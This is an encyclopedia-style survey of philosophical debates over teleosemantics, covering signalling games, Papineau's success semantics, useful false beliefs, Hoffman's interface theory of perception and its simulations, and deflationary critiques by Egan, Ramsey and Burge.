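This difficulty points to a more general one, that a Lewis game begins with a list of states. In the earlier frog example, something small, dark and moving is present on 98 of every 100 occasions when the signal occurs, and it is food on 70 of those 98. Suppose that a frog gains 1 from a meal and loses 0.1 from a wasted snap, and that a frog without signals would do best never to snap. If the model has only two states, "small, dark, moving thing" and "nothing there", snapping in the first state gains about 0.69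 on average, so the signal means that a small, dark, moving thing is present. If the model divides the first state into food and non-food, snapping is beneficial only when there is food, so the signal means "food".

The recipe therefore gives something like Neander's answer or Millikan's, depending on how the modeller describes the world. Requiring the modeller to separate any states that differ in their payoffs would bring back the objection that Millikan's contents are too specific. A healthy fly and an infected one also differ in their payoffs, so the signal would then mean "uninfected food".

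William Harms avoids the choice by leaving external states out of the model and defining contents in terms of the sender's sensory states and their payoffs. It is less clear how such a content could be about a fly and not just the stimulation the fly causes. Barrett warns against assuming that the states signals come to distinguish are natural kinds. In one of his simulations, the players developed a simple grammar and terms that seemed to stand for natural kinds. They had divided up the states this way only because it brought rewards, and other divisions would have served them equally well.

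## Why true beliefs tend to help, and whether accuracy is a separate norm

In a signalling game, the payoffs determine which acts are successes. When a person acts on a belief, success depends on what the person wants, and the same belief can lead to different acts. David Papineau's theory of belief therefore begins with desires. It implies that true beliefs are closely connected to getting what one wants. Some critics think the theory makes this connection trivial, and others deny that accuracy has anything to do with biological function.

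### Desires first

In Papineau's theory, much as in Millikan's, a desire's content is the effect that the desire has the function of producing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this function may come from natural selection or from an individual's learning from rewards.

A desire for water can have a long chain of effects, from drinking to good health to leaving offspring. To single out one of them, Papineau borrows Neander's notion of a specific function, which is roughly the most immediate effect that a component is responsible for. Hearts help supply the body with oxygen, but if oxygen fails to arrive, the lungs may be the cause, so only pumping is specific to the heart. Likewise, a desire for water has fulfilled its specific function once water is in the body, even if the stomach is malfunctioning and the water does no good. The desire is therefore for water, not for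 health or offspring. Critics doubt that this removes all the indeterminacy. One could ask, for example, why the desire has not fulfilled its function as soon as water reaches the mouth.

Papineau then defines a belief's truth condition as the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the accompanying desires. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 discussed a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that the chicken believes they are poisonous. He meant this to apply only to simple beliefs, but in 1990 J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs. The resulting theory, success semantics, requires no history of selection. Papineau adds such a history to explain what desires are for without presupposing that they have content.

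Suppose that Joan is hungry:

1. Her desire has the function of getting her food, so getting food satisfies it.
2. The desire and a belief, B, together make her go to the fridge and open it.
3. Doing this gets her food if there is food in the fridge, and not otherwise.
4. So B is the belief that there is food in the fridge.

Because of the words "and not otherwise", B does not mean that there is cheese in the fridge. Cheese would guarantee success, but ham would do just as well.

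Even so, a person can succeed by acting on a false belief. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) describes someone who believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Whyte answers that a belief must be true if *all* the actions it would produce are to succeed. The same traveller would miss the train if they went by the station clock. Papineau's answer is closer to Millikan's treatment of bees that find nectar by luck. If a thirsty monkey sets off for a dried-up stream and finds a pool on the way, its belief has not performed its own function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream.

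### New desires, other beliefs and locked doors

No selection process has favoured a desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, because presumably nobody has had that desire before. A desire for sunny weather cannot bring about sunshine, so it is hard to see how producing sunshine could be its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Papineau could reply by appealing to concepts. Once basic desires and beliefs have content, so do the concepts in them, and people can combine those concepts in new ways. The concept of sunshine might get its content from beliefs that help people decide when to hang out washing, and then occur in the desire for sunny weather. On this reply, selection directly fixes the contents of basic desires only. Explaining the rest requires an account of concepts, which teleosemanticists have not yet worked out.

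A second problem is that Joan does not act on B alone. If she is wrong about where the fridge is, she will go hungry even though there is food in it. Papineau therefore applies his formula to whole sets of beliefs, and finds the truth condition of each belief by comparing the sets it belongs to. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, likens this to solving simultaneous equations. Suppose that when Joan wants to eat, she acts on B and the belief that the fridge is in the kitchen, and when she wants to feed Sam, she acts on B and the belief that Sam is hungry. The first act succeeds if there is food in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen, and the second if there is food in the fridge and Sam is hungry. The condition common to both is that there is food in the fridge.

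Strictly, they share slightly more, since both also guarantee that *either* the fridge is in the kitchen *or* Sam is hungry. To remove this extra clause, we must consider further sets, including some in which B works with the belief that Sam is not hungry. The method therefore depends on what Joan would do if her other beliefs were different, as well as what she actually does.

Even if all of Joan's beliefs are true, someone may have locked the fridge. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief is false when the fridge is locked. Nanay argues that the reply fails however we define the extra belief:

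- It might be a belief that people need in order to act at all. But although Joan must not believe that the fridge is locked, she need not have any belief that it is unlocked. People also often try things that they think have only some chance of working.
- It might be whatever belief would guarantee success if it were true along with the others. But then success semantics is true by definition and explains nothing.

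Dokic and Engel proposed that beliefs about obstacles are implicit. If Joan opens the fridge, her experience would justify her in believing that it was unlocked, and in that sense she already believes it. González de Prado Salas objects that on this account she has the belief only when she succeeds. The theory can explain her failure only if she has a false belief, and pulling at a locked door does not justify anyone in believing that it is unlocked.

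Nanay applies the theory only to the simple states that immediately guide action, and requires only that correct states make success more likely. Teleosemanticists could also drop the word "guarantee" and ask what made the difference when past actions based on beliefs like B succeeded. Fridges were usually unlocked whether or not anyone believed there was food in them, so an unlocked door is a background condition, like the oxygen that diving beavers need. This reply gives up the false claim that actions based on true beliefs always succeed.

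### From truth to success and fitness

Papineau explains the link between truth and fitness in two steps. Acting on true beliefs tends to satisfy desires, because a belief's truth condition is the condition under which actions based on it satisfy desires. Satisfying desires has tended to increase fitness or bring rewards, because selection or learning favoured those desires for their effects.

Both steps have exceptions. The locked fridge is an exception to the first. An addict's true belief that a dealer is at home is an exception to the second, because it helps the addict satisfy a harmful desire.

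Papineau holds that we use the notion of content mainly to explain success. If we wanted to explain only how someone's arms moved while they were setting lobster traps, the state of their brain and muscles would be enough. To explain why they caught lobsters, we also have to mention where the lobsters were. They put their traps in a certain bay because they believed there were lobsters there, and they caught some because the belief was true.

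### Is this explanation trivial?

Shea's charge of circularity, which Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised briefly in 1996, applies to beliefs as well as alarms. If a belief's truth condition is whatever makes actions based on it succeed, then saying that an action succeeded because the belief was true may seem uninformative. A teleosemanticist could accept that truth does not explain success, but Artiga advises against this because there would be little point in explaining content if content explained nothing.

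Artiga's own reply, as with the alarm, is that content depends on past successes, whereas truth depends on how things are now. In Joan's case, past successes made B a belief about food in the fridge. She ate tonight because B led her to the fridge and there was food in it, and neither fact depends on tonight's success.

This reply suits Millikan's theory but not Papineau's formula as it stands. The formula brings in the past only through desires. Like Whyte's, it defines B's truth condition by what would satisfy Joan's desires now, and Artiga accepts that the objection is a real difficulty for success semantics. Papineau's later work suggests a remedy. It gives a belief its own function, that of fitting behaviour to a certain condition, and on his view functions depend on history.

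Suppose every fridge began to lock itself at night. On the historical version, B would still mean that there is food in the fridge. It would often be true, but people who acted on it at night would go hungry. Whether true beliefs lead to success therefore depends on what the world is like. On Whyte's version, B's truth condition would presumably come to include the fridge's being unlocked, so true beliefs would still lead to success whatever happened.

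Shea is still partly right to complain that such explanations only fit today's success into a pattern of earlier successes. A full explanation of why beliefs like B lead to meals when they are true would have to describe how eyes, legs and fridges work. But this limit applies to functions in general, just as saying that the heart's function is to pump blood does not explain how it pumps.

The objection is weakest for new beliefs. Papineau doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks before he wrote the sentence. If someone now acts on this belief and gets a good toothpick, citing the belief's truth cannot just restate its earlier successes, because it had none. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* also argues, against Godfrey-Smith, that content can explain success even on theories that define content partly by success. But truth cannot explain the first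 useful responses in a lineage, because content depends on what happened beforehand, and those responses came before there was any content.

### Useful false beliefs

Selection can favour an alarm that is false ten times out of eleven, and Stephen Stich argued in 1990 that something similar can happen with beliefs. Selection may favour animals that wrongly judge many foods to be poisonous, because missing a meal does less harm than eating poison. This refutes the claim that selection always favours the most accurate method, but it does not show that the false beliefs themselves are useful, because an animal still loses a meal each time it refuses safe food.

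In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett looked for beliefs that are false but useful in themselves. To qualify, a belief must have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past, not just lucky. It must be more than a by-product of a usefully biased system. It must also be a real belief, since an animal could avoid a food as a precaution without believing it is poisonous. Cases like Stich's seem to fail at least one of the last two conditions.

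McKay and Dennett illustrate by-products with a car mirror that makes objects look farther away than they are. The mirror is useful because it gives a wider field of view, and the distortion comes with that. Their closest example of a device whose distortion is itself useful is an imaginary alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night to give its owner extra time. The trick would stop working once the owner found out.

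Of the candidates they examined, only "positive illusions", which include overly favourable beliefs about oneself, met the conditions. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, report that some commentators saw no convincing evidence for useful false beliefs, while others thought such beliefs were obviously widespread.

Papineau supposes, without claiming that it is true, that most people overestimate their social standing and that this has the biological purpose of keeping them enterprising. The belief would then perform a function *because* it is false. Papineau replies that the belief has two functions, just as large earlobes could help with both hearing and temperature control. One is to maintain self-esteem, which it can do even if it is false, and the other is to guide action towards whatever the person currently wants, which requires it to be true.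 For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because they wrongly believe they are popular will not get the money.

Positive illusions would therefore refute the principle that a belief performs its functions only when it is true. They would not refute Papineau's theory, because he can say which function fixes content without presupposing content. He explains the contents of desires first and then appeals to the belief's role in satisfying them. It is less clear what he should say about a belief that only ever gave comfort. If no action depended on such a belief, it could get its content only from the concepts it contained.

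### Burge's separation of accuracy from function

Tyler Burge argues that accuracy could not be a biological function even if accurate perceptions were always useful. His 2010 book, quoted in Graham's *The function of perception* (2014), describes a "root mismatch" between accuracy and biological function. Accuracy is a relation between a state and what it represents, whereas biological functions concern practical benefits to survival and reproduction. Detecting a predator does not in itself benefit an animal, but escaping does. Burge concludes that the function of a so-called predator detector is to start an escape, not to detect predators.

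Accuracy does not guarantee biological success, and an animal can succeed without it. An animal may see exactly where a fox is but fail to escape because it has injured its leg. Another may mistake a fox for a wolf and still escape by running away.

Teleosemanticists can explain the first case by distinguishing, as Shea does, between a behaviour's function and the conditions that explain its past successes. Accuracy depends on whether those conditions hold now, so an animal can represent its situation accurately and still fail for another reason, such as an injured leg.

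The second case is harder, because it is no accident that running away works against foxes as well as wolves. If the animal's state only makes it run, a consumer-based theory implies that the state represents something like a dangerous animal, so the animal has made no mistake. The animal makes a mistake only if the state also guides behaviour that suits wolves but not foxes, such as hiding in a burrow that only a fox could enter. Someone who agrees with Burge will say that the animal can mistake a fox for a wolf even if it has no use for telling them apart.

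Graham argues that perceptual systems do have the function of representing things accurately. He grants that selection does not favour accuracy for its own sake, but points out that Burge's argument requires a function to further fitness *in itself*. Hardly anything passes that test except surviving and reproducing. Pumping blood fails because it helps only if the blood carries oxygen to organs that need it, and starting an escape fails because it does not help an animal that then runs off a cliff.

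Biologists identify functions by working out how each part contributes to the survival and reproduction of the whole organism. Graham thinks accuracy has a clear place in such an explanation, and cites the vision scientist Stephen Palmer in support. Animals need to approach food, shelter and mates, and to avoid predators and steep drops. Vision helps by giving them accurate information about where these things are from a safe distance. Palmer adds that vision is only as accurate as it needs to be, so its function may be to provide information that is accurate enough.

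This is a good answer to Burge, but it supports teleosemantics less than it might seem to. Graham assumes that perceptions have contents, and so can be accurate, when he explains why accurate perceptions are useful. He concludes that Burge shows at best that content does not reduce to function, but most teleosemanticists hold that it does. They have to describe the same history without mentioning accuracy, as selection for states that corresponded to conditions such as a nearby predator, and then argue that accuracy is just this correspondence.

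### Does correctness prescribe anything?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, teleosemanticists treat the norms of function and content as descriptive, so no "ought" follows from them alone. This lets them call accuracy a norm without claiming that animals *ought* to represent things accurately. That claim would require them to derive an "ought" from facts about evolution, and the philosopher David Hume warned against inferring what ought to be from what is.

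Shea takes the same view of correctness. A bee's dance may represent that there is nectar 250 metres away in the direction of the sun. The dance is correct if there is nectar there and incorrect if not, but calling it incorrect does not imply that the bee ought to have danced differently. We distinguish correct dances from incorrect ones because the difference helps to explain why other bees do or don't find nectar.

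Shea makes this claim only about signals between animals and about representations within the brain that are not states of the whole person. Beliefs may be different, since we criticise people for believing things without evidence. Graham connects this kind of assessment with function, arguing that a belief is warranted if it comes from a normally functioning process whose function is to reliably produce true beliefs. But a function does not by itself give anyone a reason to want it performed. If McKay and Dennett are right, selection also favoured a tendency to think too well of oneself, and a person who discovers this has no duty to keep thinking that way.

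## Whether perception represents usefulness or the world's structure

Palmer's claim that vision is useful because it is accurate is the standard view among vision scientists. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that because selection favours animals that leave more offspring, their signals should carry information about how useful things are to them, whether or not this matches how things are in themselves. If Hoffman is right, a theory that derives content from selection may imply that perception represents usefulness and little else.

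### Hoffman's evolutionary games

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash's *The interface theory of perception* treats a perceptual strategy as a mapping from states of the world to perceptions. In its main example, animals compete for territories that contain between 0 and 100 units of a resource such as water. The animals see only four colours, ranked from lowest to highest as red, yellow, green and blue. Payoffs are greatest near 50 units, because an animal can die of thirst with too little water or drown in too much.

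A *realist* strategy here means one that preserves the order of the measured quantity. Every territory that looks blue contains more water than any that looks green, and so on for the other colors. An *interface* strategy need not preserve this order. The one in the example maps amounts near 50 to blue, and both very small and very large amounts to red.

A realist strategy that divides the scale into quarters sees green when a territory has 50 to 75 units. It can then estimate the amount fairly well, but the payoff could be anything from nearly 100 to less than 25, and the same is true of yellow. The interface strategy ranks territories by payoff instead. In simulations, interface strategies routinely drove realist ones to extinction unless payoffs always rose, or always fell, with the quantity.

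Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps someone open a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. He concludes that physical objects, and even space and time, are part of our perceptual interface and not of the world. Teleosemanticists don't have to address that conclusion, but they do need to answer the claim that natural selection favours perceptions that track usefulness over those that track the world's structure.

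*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) proves that the proportion of possible payoff functions that preserve order approaches zero as the numbers of states and payoffs grow. With ten amounts and ten payoffs, for example, there are 10 billion ways to assign payoffs to amounts, and only 92,378 of them have payoffs that never fall as the amount rises. But the total includes functions on which payoffs vary at random between neighbouring amounts. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) points out that an animal would have no reason to perceive a quantity that had no systematic connection with payoffs. Hoffman's side can still reply that smooth payoff functions often fail to preserve order because they peak in the middle, as they do for oxygen and blood sugar.

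### One cue or two

Martínez rebuilt Hoffman's argument with a sender and a receiver inside one animal. The animal chooses among three resources, each with a detectable value between 0 and 1, such as a banana's colour on a scale from green through yellow to black. The sender assigns each resource one of four ranked signals. The receiver takes the resource with the highest-ranked signal and chooses at random if there is a tie.

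If the payoff equals the detectable value, the best code preserves order. If the payoff follows a bell curve with a peak at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the best order-preserving code does badly. Its top signal has to cover the peak and everything above it, so an animal using it to choose bananas will take a worthless black one over a fairly good greenish one.

In Martínez's second model, a beetle chooses trees by odour and bark colour, as some bark beetles do. The payoff peaks at an odour of 0.2 on dark-barked trees and 0.8 on light-barked ones, and the two kinds of tree are equally common. The sender detects only the odour, but the receiver knows the bark colour from another sense. With the order-preserving code, the receiver picks the highest-ranked signal when the bark is light and the lowest-ranked when it is dark. The table compares the average payoffs with the payoff from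 choosing at random.

| Model | Order-preserving code | Interface code | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue, payoff peak at 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.675 | 0.376 |
| Two contexts, peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.661 | 0.438 | 0.342 |

The order-preserving code wins in the second model because the sender cannot work out how useful a tree is from its odour alone. An odour of 0.8 is ideal on light bark and almost worthless on dark bark. If the sender uses one signal for odours near either peak, the receiver cannot tell good trees from bad ones, even though it knows the colour of the bark. If the sender reports the odour instead, the receiver can combine odour and bark colour, which are each of little use alone. The result reverses when the two peaks are within about one standard deviation of each other, because odour alone is then a good guide to usefulness.

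Both comparisons also depend on what the receiver can do. If the receiver in the one-cue model could prefer whichever signal had the highest average payoff, an order-preserving code that divided the scale at 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6 would earn about 0.64, nearly as much as the best interface code.

In the two-context model, the receiver that goes with the interface code ignores the bark. A different code could use blue for odours from 0.7 to 0.9, green for 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.9 to 1, yellow for 0.4 to 0.6, and red for the rest. This code does not preserve order, because green lies on both sides of blue. But a receiver that used the bark along with this code would earn about 0.64, close to the 0.661 in the table. Most of the benefit therefore comes from separating low odours from high ones, and much less from preserving order throughout.

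### One perceptual system for many tasks

An animal may also use one perceptual system for several purposes. Berke and colleagues imagine a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water but whose best food lives in fresh water. An interface tuned to egg-laying would make very fresh and very salty pools look the same, so the frog could not use it to tell which of them had the best food.

They tested this idea by simulating populations of 1,000 agents that saw 11 levels of a resource in two colours. Each agent knew which task it faced but used the same mapping from levels to colours for every task. With one task, order-preserving mappings came to dominate in 8% of simulations. This rose to 12% with five tasks and 97% with 2,000. But when just two tasks were different enough that their payoff curves barely overlapped, order-preserving mappings dominated in every simulation.

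These mappings were realist in Hoffman's sense but very coarse, since the most common ones only separated roughly the lower half of the scale from the upper half. The result also depends on the controversial assumption that perception stays the same when goals change. If a pool looked different to a hungry frog than to one about to lay eggs, each goal could have its own interface. Berke and colleagues allow that Hoffman's theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles.

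Hoffman and Manish Singh had considered multiple tasks in 2012. They saw no principled reason why more tasks should make perception more accurate, but left the question open until someone developed detailed models. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, has since proved a general result for a fixed perceptual system. Let f(w) be the value of state w for a task f. The average squared difference between two states across the animal's tasks is

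σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

If this is zero, giving both states the same signal does no harm. If it is greater than zero and there are enough signals, the best code gives them different signals.

Suppose that fresh, moderately salty and very salty water are worth 0, 1 and 0 to the frog for laying eggs, and 1, 0 and 0 for feeding. If egg-laying is the only task, σ² for fresh and very salty water is 0, so the frog can treat them alike. If the two tasks are equally common, σ² is 0.5 and the frog does better with separate signals. Hoffman's result covers the special case of a single task. But selection preserves only the distinctions that matter to some task, so an animal with many tasks may still miss much of the world's structure.

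One objection to Hoffman is that animals have to regulate some things, such as the salt in their bodies, and an interface that merges "too little" with "too much" would not show whether to eat salt or drink water. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, reply that an animal can try something and notice whether its situation improves. This would work, but an animal that could distinguish the two conditions would avoid the harm of guessing wrong. Too little salt and too much require different actions, so this case resembles Martínez's second model more than his first.

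### Carrying information and representing

People in this debate often confuse what a signal carries information about with what it represents. Hoffman and colleagues claim in their reply that selection pushes perception towards carrying no information about the state of the world, but their own example does not support this. Their interface strategy uses red for amounts from 1 to 12 and from 88 to 100. If all 100 amounts are equally likely, seeing red narrows them to 25, which is two bits of information. The interface strategy loses the order of the amounts, but seeing red gives exactly as much information as it would under a realist strategy that uses red for amounts from 1 to 25.

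More information does not always bring a higher payoff. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the task is to report the first digit. A representation that only separates {00, 01} from {10, 11} carries one bit and always gives the right answer. Another, which merges 00 with 10 but distinguishes the other two states, carries 1.5 bits on average but allows only 75% accuracy. The payoff depends on which distinctions a representation keeps. Adding distinctions without losing any cannot lower the best available payoff unless the additions use up resources. A realist strategy is therefore at a disadvantage only when signals are limited or use up resources, or when the receiver cannot make good use of them.

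*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) presents a more recent argument for Hoffman's side. Its theorem compares an animal that estimates the true state of the world and acts on that estimate with one that simply maximises its expected payoff. The second consistently does better. The earlier alarm example shows why. After an alarm, the probability of a predator is about 9%, so the most likely state is that there is none. An animal that acted on this estimate would stay put and lose about 17.5 on average, whereas it would lose less than 1 by fleeing. This is a good reason not to act on a single best guess. But heeding the alarm is useful only because the alarm tracks predators to some degree, so the theorem does not show that useful signals carry no information about the world.

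None of these results settles what a signal represents. Cohen (2015) argues in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* that we cannot say whether a perception is true until we know its content. Hoffman and colleagues answer that information theorists can measure how much information a signal carries without assigning it any content, and that logicians can assess formulas without knowing what the letters in them stand for.

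The first point is correct, but a measure of information does not make a signal true or false, as Skyrms's informational content illustrates. The second point is correct only for some formulas. One of their examples, "p and (not-p or q)", is equivalent to "p and q", so we have to know whether p and q are true to evaluate it, though they say it is false whatever p and q mean. Cohen's question about content therefore still needs an answer.

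### The jewel beetle

Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are glossy, dimpled and brown like the wing cases of females. Hoffman and colleagues cite this as an example of perception that relies on useful shortcuts rather than truth. Cohen objects that the beetle may correctly represent a glossy, dimpled, brown surface. The beetle misperceives the bottle only if it represents it as a suitable mate.

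Teleosemanticists disagree about the beetle as they do about the frog. On Neander's theory, the beetle's perception represents something glossy and brown, so the beetle perceives the bottle accurately and then does something useless. On Millikan's theory, the perception represents a female, because approaching glossy brown things helped the beetle's ancestors only when those things were females, so the perception is false. Theories on which signals represent natural kinds give a similar result.

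Even on Millikan's theory, the beetle is mistaken about what kind of thing is in front of it, so its mistake does not show that it represents only payoffs.

Hoffman and colleagues reject both of Cohen's suggestions. They argue that evolutionary theory almost certainly rules out any content according to which things in the world are glossy or brown. But their argument works only if the games showed that selection removes information about the world, and the example of red territories shows that selection need not do so.

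### Is "frog food" an objective property?

Cohen also argues that the winning strategies in Hoffman's games accurately represent payoffs. Animals detect payoffs by detecting features such as colours and shapes, so selection for representing payoffs may also be selection for representing those features.

Hoffman and colleagues reply that payoffs are not states of the world, because they disappear if the organism does. Prakash and colleagues give the example of eucalyptus leaves, which nourish a hungry koala, offer nothing to one that is full and looking for a mate, and poison a person who eats them. The payoff depends on the world, the organism, its condition and what it does. *Interfacing consciousness* repeats this point and concludes that when someone sees an apple, however they observe it, the probability that an apple is there is almost certainly zero.

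This conclusion does not follow, because a property can involve an organism without depending on how the organism perceives things. Eucalyptus leaves are food for koalas because of their chemistry and the koala's digestion. A koala could be wrong about which leaves are edible, and a biologist could discover the mistake. Being frog food is likewise an objective property, though a relational one. Martínez uses "truth" only for facts that do not depend on the subject, but he notes that an animal might still track truths about what is useful to it.

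"Frog food" also differs from a payoff in Hoffman's games. Leaves are still koala food even when a koala has just eaten and would gain nothing from them. A signal that represents food can therefore be true when eating would bring no benefit, whereas a signal that represented the current payoff would have to change as the animal ate. If Millikan's theory leads to "something good for frogs", as Martínez suspects, the content is closer to a payoff, but a frog could still get it wrong.

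Hoffman and colleagues suggest instead that perceptions are about what to do. On their view, a desktop icon represents that clicking it will open a certain file. This resembles Millikan's directive content, but it can still be true or false, because clicking opens the file only if the icon is linked to it.

When an animal uses a signal in several ways, a consumer-based theory can also assign contents that do not mention usefulness. In Martínez's second model, a high-ranked signal leads the beetle to choose a tree with light bark and to avoid one with dark bark. "This tree is a good host" would explain the success of the first response but not of the second. Both succeed because the odour is strong, so the odour's strength is the natural candidate for the signal's content. Papineau similarly finds a belief's truth condition by comparing the different actions it leads to.

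## Arguments that function does not yield content

Most of the disputes so far are about which content a signal gets from its function. Some critics doubt that function gives a signal any content. Their views range from treating content as a convenient way of talking to denying that anyone has ever had a thought with definite content.

### Egan: content as a gloss

Frances Egan argues that the sciences of the mind can explain what they set out to explain without attributing content to brain states. Her example in *How to Think about Mental Content* is a filter in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. The filter takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and calculates how quickly intensity changes across it. Sharp changes often mark the edges of objects, so vision scientists say that states at later stages of visual processing represent edges. But Marr's official description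 of the filter is purely mathematical. The filter computes a certain smoothing function, and it would compute the same function in an auditory system, where its states would have nothing to do with edges.

On Egan's view, the theory proper consists of this function, the steps that compute it, the neural structures that carry out those steps, and some facts about the environment (for example, that sharp changes in intensity tend to coincide with the boundaries of objects). Together these explain how the animal sees where things are. Saying that a state represents an edge adds a "gloss", which connects the theory to the ability it was meant to explain.

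Egan imagines a mechanism physically identical to our visual edge detector, but on a planet where light behaves differently. Its states vary with shadows instead of edges, and this helps animals there to see. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. This description would be just as accurate but less helpful to readers on either planet. Egan concludes that scientists choose contents to suit their audience.

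A teleosemanticist would answer that the two mechanisms have different histories and therefore different contents. Egan (2026) doubts that history singles out one content either. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she suggests that a scientist might interpret the frog's signal as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, as "food" to explain its survival, or as "small dark moving thing" to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

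Egan (2020) argues in *Content is pragmatic* that Shea's theory depends on a choice of this kind. Shea holds that a signal represents the condition that plays an *unmediated* part in explaining how the system performs its function. We can explain how the frog gets fed by saying that its signals correlate with food. If we say instead that they correlate with small dark things, we must add that such things are usually food. Egan replies that the food explanation is merely simpler for us, since the frog exploits both correlations equally.

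Shea answers that the difference lies in what caused the behaviour to persist. Suppose a rat sets off from location L in a maze and finds food, which reinforces the processing that led it there. As it set off, a neuron was firing whose activity correlates with being at L, but also with a little black dot on the floor there. The route led to food because it started from L, not because of the dot, so the firing represents L. Similarly, only an object's mass tips the scales, even if its volume correlates with its mass. Nor did being black help flies to nourish frogs, though Shea admits that it may be unclear whether the relevant cause was being a fly or being a nutritious flying object.

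Egan also objects that, even if one correlation is special, we can explain the animal's success by citing that correlation, without calling it representation. Shea replies that correlations may explain how a system reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. Explaining that requires the history of what stabilised the behaviour, which he takes to be part of what content is. Egan could include this history in the theory proper and still decline to call it content.

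Shea and Neander both show that causal facts can pick out a content, but Shea asks what made the response to a signal beneficial, while Neander asks what the signal was selected to respond to. Egan can still say that our interests decide which of these questions we ask, but it would not follow that the signal has no content. Orlandi (2026) points out in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing.

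Egan says that the filter's states have "mathematical content" because they represent the function's numerical inputs and outputs. Facchin (2021) argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that this content is neither determinate nor naturalistic, so it fails the usual tests for a theory of content.

### Ramsey: what makes a state a representation?

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey thinks that many cognitive scientists still talk of representations when their theories no longer need them. He begins the book by comparing them to Copernicus. People had believed in solid celestial spheres partly because something had to hold the stars in place as they revolved. Copernicus kept the spheres even though the stars stood still in his theory.

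Ward (2026) explains that Ramsey distinguishes what makes a state function as a representation from what it represents. To account for the first, a theory must show that the state's content matters to how the system works, or to our best explanation of how it works. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

Ramsey's main target is the "receptor notion", on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey thinks scientists rely on this notion when they attribute representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the trapping mechanism of the Venus flytrap. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) illustrates Ramsey's objection with skin, which darkens in the sun but does not represent the sun.

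Giving a state a function does not obviously make it a representation. A gun's firing pin has the function of striking the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger, but it is only a link in a causal chain. Ramsey raises the same objection to Dretske's recruited states. Rewards connect a rat's inner state to bar-pressing because that state reliably occurs when a light is on, but Ramsey argues that this reliability is enough for the state to work as a switch without representing the light. He is more sympathetic to map-like structures, which a system can use as stand-ins for what they represent.

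Teleosemanticists can reply that the signal's causal role explains why the frog's tongue shoots out, which happens for flies and pellets alike, but not why the frog gets fed. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* suggests changing the information that a sensory state conveys while keeping its causal role the same. Filling the frog's pond with lead pellets would do this. The signals would still trigger snaps, but the frog would go hungry because the signals no longer correlated with food.

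This reply meets Ramsey's demand if explaining success is enough. But we could explain the success of a suntan in the same way, since darker skin is useful only if more sunshine follows. Requiring a producer and a consumer would not clearly exclude this case, because skin cells send chemical signals to the cells that make pigment. Anyone who gives this reply may have to accept representations in unlikely places.

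### Burge and Rescorla: representations in bacteria and plants

Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla think that this consequence is unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Burge's argument roughly as follows:

1. A theory should attribute representations to a system only if doing so has real explanatory value, which means that the attributions can figure in distinctively psychological explanations.
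2. Teleosemantic theories attribute representations to plants, bacteria and other very simple organisms.
3. These attributions have no explanatory value.
4. So teleosemantic theories attribute representations too liberally.

Dretske's magnetic bacteria show why the third premise is attractive. Once we know how the bacteria follow the earth's magnetic field to safety, saying that their magnetosomes were accurate seems to add nothing to the explanation.

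The second premise is true of several leading theories. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Shea's is somewhat stricter. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the response is not robust enough to involve representation, but if it closes them in response to either temperature or light, it barely meets the robustness condition.

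Artiga accepts that very simple organisms have representations and argues that Burge begs the question when he denies that these representations have explanatory value. Artiga explains the red-backed salamander's behaviour by saying that staying still helped because a predator was nearby. We can explain a bacterium's escape from a harmful chemical in the same way. If Burge discounts this explanation because it isn't psychological, he has assumed that representation belongs only to psychology.

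Peter Schulte instead adopts Burge's own criterion, that representation begins with perceptual constancy. A toad's visual cells show constancy when they respond to an object's real size at different distances. Schulte describes constancy mechanisms in naturalistic terms and requires the producers of sensory representations to have them. He holds that all other representations depend on sensory ones. On this view, toads have representations, but a bacterium that simply reacts to a chemical does not.

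Patrick Butlin places the restriction on the consumer. On his view, a sensory state can be a representation without any constancy mechanism as long as its consumer is *active*. A consumer is active if one process in it generates behaviour and a distinct process coordinates that behaviour with conditions in the environment. A simple reflex would not qualify if a single process did both.

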